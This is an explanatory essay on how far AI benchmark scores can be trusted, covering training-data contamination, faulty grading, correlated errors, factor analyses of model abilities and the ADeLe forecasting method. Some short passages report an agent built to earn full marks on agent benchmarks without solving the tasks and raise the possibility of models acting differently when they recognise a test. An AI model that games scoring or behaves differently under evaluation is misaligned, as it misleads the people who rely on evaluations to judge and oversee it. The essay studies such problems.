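A language model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability being tested if the questions were in its training data, much like a student who has seen the exam in advance. This is called contamination, and it can happen because developers train on huge amounts of public text and many benchmarks are public. Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower version of the problem, in which developers keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, until those methods improve the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

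SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark on which Claude models did better than the index predicted, is a well-documented case. Its 500 problems come from the public records of 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement. In one case Google's model needed only the problem's ID number.

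These probes show that one public benchmark was in the training data of models from three rival developers, but not how much memorization raised the models' scores. A model trained on one public benchmark has probably been trained on others, so its scores on all of them will tend to be too high. This error is shared across the benchmarks, and it varies from model to model with the training data.

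Land and Bikel may have found an example. Their 114 models included six reward models, which developers use to rate other models' answers during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with wrong official answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Greater skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which.

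Benchmark designers can keep some questions private, generate new ones regularly, or mark their files with a distinctive string so that developers can filter them out of training data. These measures work less well if questions leak or developers don't filter out the marked files. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Faulty grading

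OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In one, a fix would fail unless it contained a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

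The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Bad tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but on SWE-bench Verified the two faults made each other worse instead of cancelling out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. On such problems, a model that has seen the answer passes where an equally skilled model that has not seen it fails.

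OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both benchmarks take their tasks from the histories of software projects, where people wrote the tests to check a particular change after long discussions. Averaging the two benchmarks would not have removed a fault that came from this common source. SWE-Bench Pro also had some errors in the other direction. Engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

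The problem extends well beyond coding. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because when people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

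Some of these faults should cancel out because their causes differ. Unclear instructions account for most of the faults in mathematics and science, while faulty scoring accounts for just over half of those in safety. But when Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from five coding and data-analysis benchmarks, the average score rose on all five. The errors in those benchmarks mostly lowered scores, and averaging does not cancel errors that go in the same direction.

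Errors in FrontierMath also lowered scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that, after a fuller review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores then rose across the board. Mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, which suggests that expert authorship is not enough to prevent such errors.

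Automatic scoring can also err in a model's favour. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at Berkeley built an agent that got full marks on six of eight benchmarks for AI agents without solving any of the tasks. Full marks on six tests are therefore not necessarily six independent pieces of evidence. The researchers designed the agent to do this, so the result does not show that ordinary models earn their scores in the same way.

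Developers also have commercial reasons to seek high scores on any test where rivals report theirs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks and sorts the complaints into nine groups, including poor construct validity and gaming. It describes these as "deeply interlinked problems". A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would add another error shared across tests.

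Choosing tests whose faults have different causes works better than adding similar tests. With s = 10, ten tests with an error correlation of 0.05 have a standard error of 3.8, which is lower than any number of tests with a correlation of 0.3 can reach. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Reviewers also make mistakes, but different ones from a program that checks for a function name. Such varied tests cost more, however, and together they may no longer measure a single ability, which the calculation assumes they do.

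### Can flawed tests still rank models correctly?

A shared fault may not matter to the many users who only want to know which model is better. The best evidence for this comes from FrontierMath, where the correction affected 42% of the problems, yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models ranked similarly before and after it. This fits Hardt's view that rankings carry over better than scores.

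Suppose a fifth of a test's official answers are wrong, spread evenly over the problems, and no model happens to give the same wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of the problems correctly will score 72%, and one that answers 50% correctly will score 40%. Both scores are too low and the gap between them has shrunk, but the models are still ranked correctly.

To see how much difference this makes, apply the earlier calculation to two models, with forty tests, s = 10 and r = 0.3, and assume that the private parts of their errors are unrelated. If the common part is the same for both models, it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap between the scores then has a standard error of only 1.9 points, compared with 5.6 for each score alone. If the common parts are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is 8.0 points. A wrong answer key is close to the first case because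 every model is graded against the same key. Contamination can be close to the second because each developer has its own training data.

Rankings can also change easily when models have similar scores. When Wang and colleagues dropped every flagged task from SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one system rose from fifteenth to seventh and another fell from fifth to thirteenth. Those two systems ended up only half a point apart, so their order means little. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, the leader stayed first while another system rose from seventh to second.

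Removing any tasks from a benchmark will change the order of close competitors to some extent. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in which removing badly written questions changed the rankings more than removing questions at random. The badly written questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so the writing was not necessarily the cause. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions more direct evidence from an audit of database-query benchmarks, where correcting the questions and reference answers could change which methods ranked highest.

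A ranking is therefore enough for a software firm choosing between two coding assistants, provided that the firm's work resembles the tests, the gap is wide and neither model has had more exposure to the answers. It is not enough for a regulator who must decide whether a model needs special safeguards. Suppose safeguards are required at a score of 70 or above, and three models have true scores of 72, 76 and 80. If every test gives scores that are eight points too low, the models will score 64, 68 and 72. The ranking will be correct, but two of the three models will not get the safeguards they need.

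## Do the scores reflect one ability or many?

If one ability drives all of a model's scores, a few good tests describe the whole model, and a hospital can take a high physics score as a reason to expect the model to write decent letters to patients. If the scores come from many separate abilities, the hospital can't judge an untested skill from tests of other skills, however many it runs.

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

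That small gap makes it harder to justify talking about a model's "mathematical ability". Agreement between mathematics tests is not enough to show that they measure such an ability. Ryan Kearns explains in his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that they should also agree with each other more than they agree with tests of history or geography. Otherwise, the scores are no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's benchmarks meet this condition, but only by a small margin.

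### Components and factors

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, which is too many correlations to interpret by eye. Principal component analysis condenses them. A chart of two tests could show each model as a dot, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If the two scores are closely correlated, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line along which the dots are most spread out, and a model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation, such as being better at coding than at mathematics. The method is the same for forty tests, except that the chart has forty dimensions.

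Researchers usually report the share of the total variation in scores (the variance) that the first component captures. Suppose there are p tests, all on the same scale, and every pair has the same positive correlation r. Then:

share of the first component = [1 + (p − 1)r] / p

With r = 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 62.5% for four and 51% for forty. A study with few tests will therefore report a larger share than a study with many, even if the tests agree equally well in both.

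Factor analysis begins with an assumption about where scores come from. Each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus an error that belongs to that test alone. With two factors, a model's score on test j is:

score_j = a_j F₁ + b_j F₂ + error_j

F₁ and F₂ are the model's two abilities, and the weights a_j and b_j, called loadings, measure how much the test depends on each. Principal component analysis has no error term, so, as Kearns points out, it can treat the quirks of a test, such as a strict answer format, as part of an ability. With either method, researchers have to name each factor themselves, based on which tests have high loadings on it.

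### One factor or three?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%), and concluded that language model capabilities "are not monolithic".

Most later studies found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Across 12 tests, it found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Kearns puts the general factor's share of the variance at 65.6%. Ilić and Gignac note that the equivalent factor in people accounts for 40% to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded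 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave fairly similar weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second was barely larger than random numbers would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham could not identify this pattern until a colleague recognised it as Claude. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

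The one-factor and three-factor findings conflict less than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor is based on four tests of how well a model handles ordinary text, mostly by predicting the next word. The later studies used exams and practical tasks instead, so they had little chance of finding this factor. Language modelling formed a separate factor partly because of instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

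The three factors were also related. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so a broader ability could lie behind both. Nearly the same scores can be described as three related abilities or as one general ability plus some specific ones. The sample was also very small, with only 29 models for an analysis of 27 tasks. Burnell and colleagues' factor model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, and researchers normally want at least 0.90. They acknowledged the poor fit and checked their result with another method that works better with small samples.

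Even a dominant factor leaves a good deal unexplained. Suppose a general factor accounts for 66% of the variance on some test, and models' scores on that test have a standard deviation of 15 points. Someone who predicts a model's score from its general ability alone will typically be off by 15 × √0.34, or about 9 points. Some of that error is noise in the test, but some reflects the model's real strengths and weaknesses. A buyer choosing between three models of about equal general ability can't use the general factor to separate them, so her choice depends on the other 34%.

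### Newer and bigger models are better at everything

A sample that includes both GPT-2 and this year's models will show high correlations between almost any two tests, because GPT-2 is bad at all of them. Epoch AI warns about this in its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, so they will tend to correlate with any other benchmark that covers a long period. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other benchmarks may be lower.

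Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only each model's distance above or below the line. The share dropped to 77%. So the passage of time inflates the general factor but does not create it, and a model that is good at mathematics for its release date is usually good at coding for its release date too.

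Krakauer also split the models into generations and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

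Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest when every developer relied on larger models and more data, and weakened once they began to specialise in reasoning, tools and code. That may be right, but the last row is almost worthless as evidence. To see what chance alone would produce, he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models thousands of times. About one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and four models would reach that figure by chance even more often. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

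The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, because he found a similar fall with five benchmarks (92% to 77%, with seven models in each period). But part of the fall may come from a narrower range of scores, which weakens correlations even if nothing about the underlying abilities has changed. The later period is half as long, and several of these benchmarks were close to saturation by then, so the models' scores probably differed less.

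His claim that models gain in one area at the expense of another does not hold up. He based it on the correlations between the five benchmarks after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the first component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one benchmark must be offset by negative scores on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not getting better at code makes a model worse at anything else.

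Like age, size can be mistaken for an ability. Kearns analysed 4,395 open-weight models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. Models with more weights tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was a stand-in for size rather than an ability.

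Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that an AI model's size influences its abilities, that its abilities influence its scores, and that each test adds its own error. He also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one like the Epoch index's. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this to show that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But when he used the S-shaped curve and left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor split because of the new curve, not because he accounted for size.

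The structured model also predicted scores on a withheld set of puzzles with a smaller average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). A bigger model may do better on everything because its size gives it more general ability, so the effect of size is compatible with a general ability. Similarly, children read better as they get older, but reading is more than a stand-in for age. When Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that do well on one set still tend to do well on others.

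### Deep or contingent?

Burnham describes two worlds that would each produce the scores we see. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

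Models would improve at mathematics, coding and medicine together whether the scores reflect one ability or many. If one developer has ten times as much money as another and spends it on training data for every skill its customers care about, its models will beat its rival's on nearly every test. A factor analysis will then find a strong general factor, although the developer paid for each skill separately. Comparing only models of the same age doesn't remove this effect, because budgets differ even among developers releasing models in the same month. Krakauer finds that the general factor persists among models released close together, and he regards this as his best evidence that it is more than a statistical by-product. This is good evidence against time as the explanation, but it does little to rule out differences in spending.

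Psychologists have argued about whether human test scores reflect one ability or many since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer borrows that debate's distinction between psychometric g and psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores, while psychological g would be a real capacity in the mind that causes the regularity. Someone can accept that psychometric g exists and deny that psychological g does.

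Godfrey Thomson did so in 1916, by arguing that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test adds up a person's level on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each measures, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the first component of ten such tests accounts for 55% of the variance. Although the example includes no general ability, that share is larger than researchers usually find in people.

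Language model benchmarks overlap in this way too. Nearly all of them require a model to read English, follow instructions and keep track of what it has already written. A model that gets better at following instructions will score higher on many benchmarks at once. This looks like an increase in general ability, but it will not help with a task where the model already follows the instructions and fails for other reasons.

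Both worlds have precedents in the history of AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. He thinks developers' purchases of specialised training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy this material if improving one general ability were enough, although training on one industry's tasks may also help with others.

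In a deep world, a hospital can be somewhat reassured by a model's high overall score even if nobody has tested the model on discharge letters. The hospital should ask whether any developer had a reason to train for that task if it is in a contingent world. Progress would also be more fragile there, because each improvement would need its own investment.

### Abilities that correlations cannot detect

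The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 abilities it defines in advance, makes the more basic objection that factor analysis finds abilities only through differences between models. If every model in a sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, no factor will represent it.

Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, which is a poor guide to what they can do. If fifty models all read English perfectly, reading will not appear in the results, even if every test depends on it, because no model loses marks for it. If none of the fifty can remember anything from one conversation to the next, the analysis will not reveal that either, though a hospital would certainly want to know it.

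This matters less in people, because the pattern of human abilities changes slowly and psychologists have spent decades assembling varied tests. The ADeLe Team argue that AI research has neither advantage. New models replace old ones every few months, so few models may have an ability one year, many but not all the next, and all of them the year after. The tests are also skewed towards certain abilities. Burnham's, for instance, were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. The ADeLe Team blame these two problems for the conflicting counts of one, two and three factors. The language-modelling factor, which appeared or disappeared depending on whether four tests were included, is a good example.

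They also find it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged, with surprising failures next to impressive successes. Both claims can be true, because models may differ from one another mainly along one dimension and still, as a group, be strangely uneven by human standards.

A four-ability version of the Epoch index from September 2026 illustrates this because it includes people on the same scale as the models. Most people get nearly everything right on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. Ranking people and models by a single ability therefore can't match the results of both tests. Including people makes obvious a difference that hardly shows among the models alone.

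The four abilities it estimates are solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long practical tasks, and answering the questions in older benchmarks. Together they predict left-out scores much better than a single ability does. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and at first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only with added assumptions, including that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the one before. Four abilities gave a stable answer under those assumptions, but other data might support more. Answering older benchmarks may not be a distinct ability, since nobody has run most of those benchmarks on current models.

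More varied tests don't necessarily show whether scores reflect one ability or many. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity in six areas instead of using the usual exams. Across 83 models, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. To check whether this factor was just general ability, the analysis removed whatever the models' scores on a set of letter-puzzle analogies could predict, and the factor remained. But one short reasoning test is an imperfect measure of general ability, so this adjustment leaves much of that ability in the scores. The remaining factor could be creativity or the part of general ability that the letter puzzles didn't measure.

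### How to tell the two worlds apart

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and whose answers could not have been in the training data, then checking whether models rank on it as they do overall. A similar ranking would favour the deep world, because nobody will have trained for the task, while a ranking unrelated to general capability would favour the contingent world.

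He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure that a task that seems odd to people is unusual for a model. Researchers also pay most attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, and a collection of those would make the general factor look weaker than it is. Whoever runs the test should therefore choose the tasks before seeing any scores and publish all the results. Comparing models of similar age and size would also help, because otherwise the newest and biggest will probably score highest whether there is one ability or many.

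Even then, a positive result would be open to Thomson's objection, because the unusual task might require the same reading and instruction-following as the other tasks. Kearns points out more generally that observing scores cannot establish causes, and that researchers will have to intervene in the models themselves.

The most direct intervention would be to change one skill and see what else changes. Researchers could make several copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training on a different skill, such as mathematics, contract law or chess. They would then test every copy on all of these skills and on others that no copy had practised. In a purely deep world, the copy trained on mathematics would improve at law and chess about as much as at mathematics, while in a purely contingent world each copy would improve only at what it had practised.

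The result would probably fall in between, and measuring the size of the spillover would be more useful than deciding which side is right. A regulator could reasonably rely on a general score if a ten-point gain in mathematics came with an eight-point gain in law, but she would need a law test if the gain in law were only half a point. The experiment would also need another copy of the model, trained for just as long on ordinary text, to show how much of the gain came from extra training of any kind. Researchers could run the experiment today on small open-weight models, but spillover may depend on model size, and only the developers of the largest models can easily check that.

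## Can combined scores predict results on new tasks?

We can check whether scores predict results on new tasks without first settling whether they reflect one ability or many. Prediction is also the fairest test of whether a set of evaluations describes a system accurately, because people can check a forecast made in advance without agreeing on what "reasoning" means. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, goes further and argues that prediction is the purpose of evaluation. Universities use admission tests because they expect the scores to predict success at university. A hospital that judges a model fit to draft letters is likewise predicting that next month's letters will be acceptable.

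### What averages hide

An average score is a poor basis for predicting results on new tasks. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin, so a forecast of 10% errors would have been far off for both groups. The average also depends on whose faces are in the test, and the same program would have scored much higher on a set of light-skinned faces.

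A better forecast requires the result for each test item and some description of the item. Evaluators normally have these results, but Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported them. That figure is old, and HELM's makers did publish their item-level results. Burnell and colleagues want all evaluators to do so routinely. They also want designers to label each item with the features that might make it hard, vary those features systematically, and break down scores by feature.

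Breaking down an overall result can change a decision. One AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A clinic that knew only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, but it would probably use both if it also knew about the missed cancers. The drawback is that someone has to label every item by reading it and judging what makes it hard.

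### How ADeLe works

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do the labelling. They call their method ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. They published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each defining a scale for one kind of demand a task can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Every scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above, with three example tasks at each level. Each step up should cut the share of people who could answer correctly by roughly a factor of ten. On the scales for academic knowledge, levels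 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Each question also gets a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three rating each question, and met to resolve their larger disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. It was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences, the scale that includes medicine.

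One of the questions is about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 each for logical reasoning, understanding text and unusualness, and 2 or less for everything else.

The next step is to measure a model's abilities. Researchers run the model on all the questions and, for each scale, plot its success rate against the level of demand. A question rated 4 for natural sciences may be hard for some other reason, so at each level they keep only questions with no higher rating on any other scale. The question about the 58-year-old man therefore counts towards the model's curve for applied sciences but not towards its curve for natural sciences. They then fit a logistic curve, like the Epoch index's, to the success rates:

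P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Here l is the level of demand, k is the slope and a is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If k were 1, it would get 79% of the questions right at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

This ability estimate is more stable than an average score. Llama answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions on its natural-science curve correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would push Llama's average below 40%. Its estimated ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change. Adding or removing other models would not change the estimate either, though it can change every score on an index like Epoch AI's.

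The 18 abilities form the model's profile, which anyone can compare with the demands of a new question. Suppose a clinic's model has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and 4.8 in logical reasoning, but only 3.5 in applied sciences. The question about the 58-year-old man requires 5 in applied sciences, so with k = 1 the model has about an 18% chance of success. The comparison also suggests that the model would probably fail because of a lack of medical knowledge rather than poor reasoning. If the clinic supplied a reference page that reduced the demand for applied sciences to 3, natural sciences would become the hardest part, and the chance of success would rise to about 57%.

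Zhou and colleagues made their main forecasts differently. For each AI model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. They used the model's record of right and wrong answers to train the forest to predict, from a question's 19 numbers, whether the model would get it right. The forest did not use the text of the questions or the ability profile, so the profile makes the forecasts easier to interpret but does not contribute to their accuracy.

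### How good are the forecasts?

Zhou and colleagues scored the forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of successes a predictor identifies against the share of failures it labels as successes, as the threshold for predicting success changes. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong.

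For instance, suppose a predictor forecast a 90%, 80% and 40% chance of success on three questions the model got right, and 60% and 20% on two it got wrong. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek's R1 family. They compared ADeLe's ratings with two other predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a random forest given the average of the numerical codes for each question's words. The other was a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the stronger models.

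| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Retrained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the retrained Llama did as well as ADeLe, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training ADeLe's forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor. ADeLe's advantage grew as the tasks became less familiar. On unseen benchmarks, the word codes did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the forest had learned which words went with success on the old benchmarks and that pattern did not hold on the new ones.

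The model's overall average, the figure most people have, gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5. It can help a firm choose between models, but not predict which of next week's jobs will go wrong.

On unseen tasks, ADeLe's forecasts were typically about two percentage points away from the actual success rates, compared with seven or eight for the retrained Llama. This accuracy matters to anyone who wants to set a rule such as "send the case to a doctor if the chance of success is below 90%".

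The ADeLe Team report that GPT-4o was the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks and 0.851 on unseen ones. In an article for Microsoft Research, they describe the method as predicting performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The matching figure in the results is the AUROC for familiar tasks, which is not a measure of accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would have been 71% accurate with an AUROC of only 0.5.

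The forecasts worsened more on unseen benchmarks for models that reason at length before answering than for other models. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen ones, while GPT-4o's fell only to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to their collection, which has only 20 benchmarks and few questions that are hard for the strongest models. They expect broader data to prevent much of this drop, but they have not yet shown that it would.

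### Checking the benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues use the same ratings to test whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim, and they look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover too narrow a range of the ability it is meant to measure. If every question needs the same level of logical reasoning, the scores cannot measure how much logical reasoning a model can manage. A benchmark lacks specificity if success also depends on abilities the designers did not mean to test.

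They found both faults. A civil service examination described as a test of logical reasoning also made heavy demands on nearly every other ability. TimeQA and two similar benchmarks were meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

The ADeLe Team later scored 14 benchmarks for validity. The scores match the number of abilities that a benchmark is claimed to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it is claimed to measure or does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. MMLU-Pro scored 17%, and nine of the 14 scored zero, including law-school and college admission tests.

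A benchmark that scores zero here can still be useful. A law-school admission test may still predict who will do well in law school, because law school also requires a mixture of abilities. But the low scores are a good reason to distrust benchmark labels. If a developer reports 70% on a "reasoning" benchmark, a buyer cannot assume that the other 30% were failures of reasoning. The scores given to benchmarks depend on GPT-4o's ratings and on how the ADeLe Team translated each benchmark's stated purpose into the team's 18 categories.

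### Newer models and longer tasks

None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much stronger models and agents have appeared since they built the collection, and have asked other researchers to help extend it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses ability profiles for 21 models, none of them Claude models. All of its data come from text questions answered without tools. It examines how abilities have grown over time, and does not test whether ADeLe can predict individual successes and failures for newer models.

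The best of those 21 models have abilities above 5 on every scale, although no question in the collection has a rating above 5. If a model still gets most level-5 questions right, the level at which it would fail half the time has to be estimated by extending the curve. Zhou and colleagues constrain the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. This is reasonable, but it means a score of 7 depends partly on an assumption about tasks nobody has given the model.

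For longer tasks, one can try to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a doubling for every five points on its index, gives:

H = H₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5)

C is the model's index score and H its predicted horizon, while C₀ and H₀ are the same figures for a reference model. GPT-5.5 Pro's range on the index was 159.0 to 164.9, so even if the rule is exact, its longest predicted horizon is 2^(5.9/5), or about 2.3, times its shortest. This is precise enough for following the field's progress, but a firm with a six-hour job would not learn much from a prediction of between four and nine hours.

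The index and the horizons have both risen over the years, so a close match between them would be weak evidence unless the index predicted horizons better than a model's release date does. For instance, it might identify which of two models released in the same month can handle longer tasks. The index may underestimate Claude's horizons, because Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and METR's tasks include software engineering.

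Scores on ADeLe's scale for task length support METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. Each level means about ten times as much work as the one below it, except at the bottom of the scale, and level 5 means at least 16 hours for a competent person. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found that the best models' scores rose in roughly a straight line over time, which implies exponential growth in hours. ADeLe's hours are hard to compare directly with METR's, however, because a long written question is a different kind of task from a long software project.

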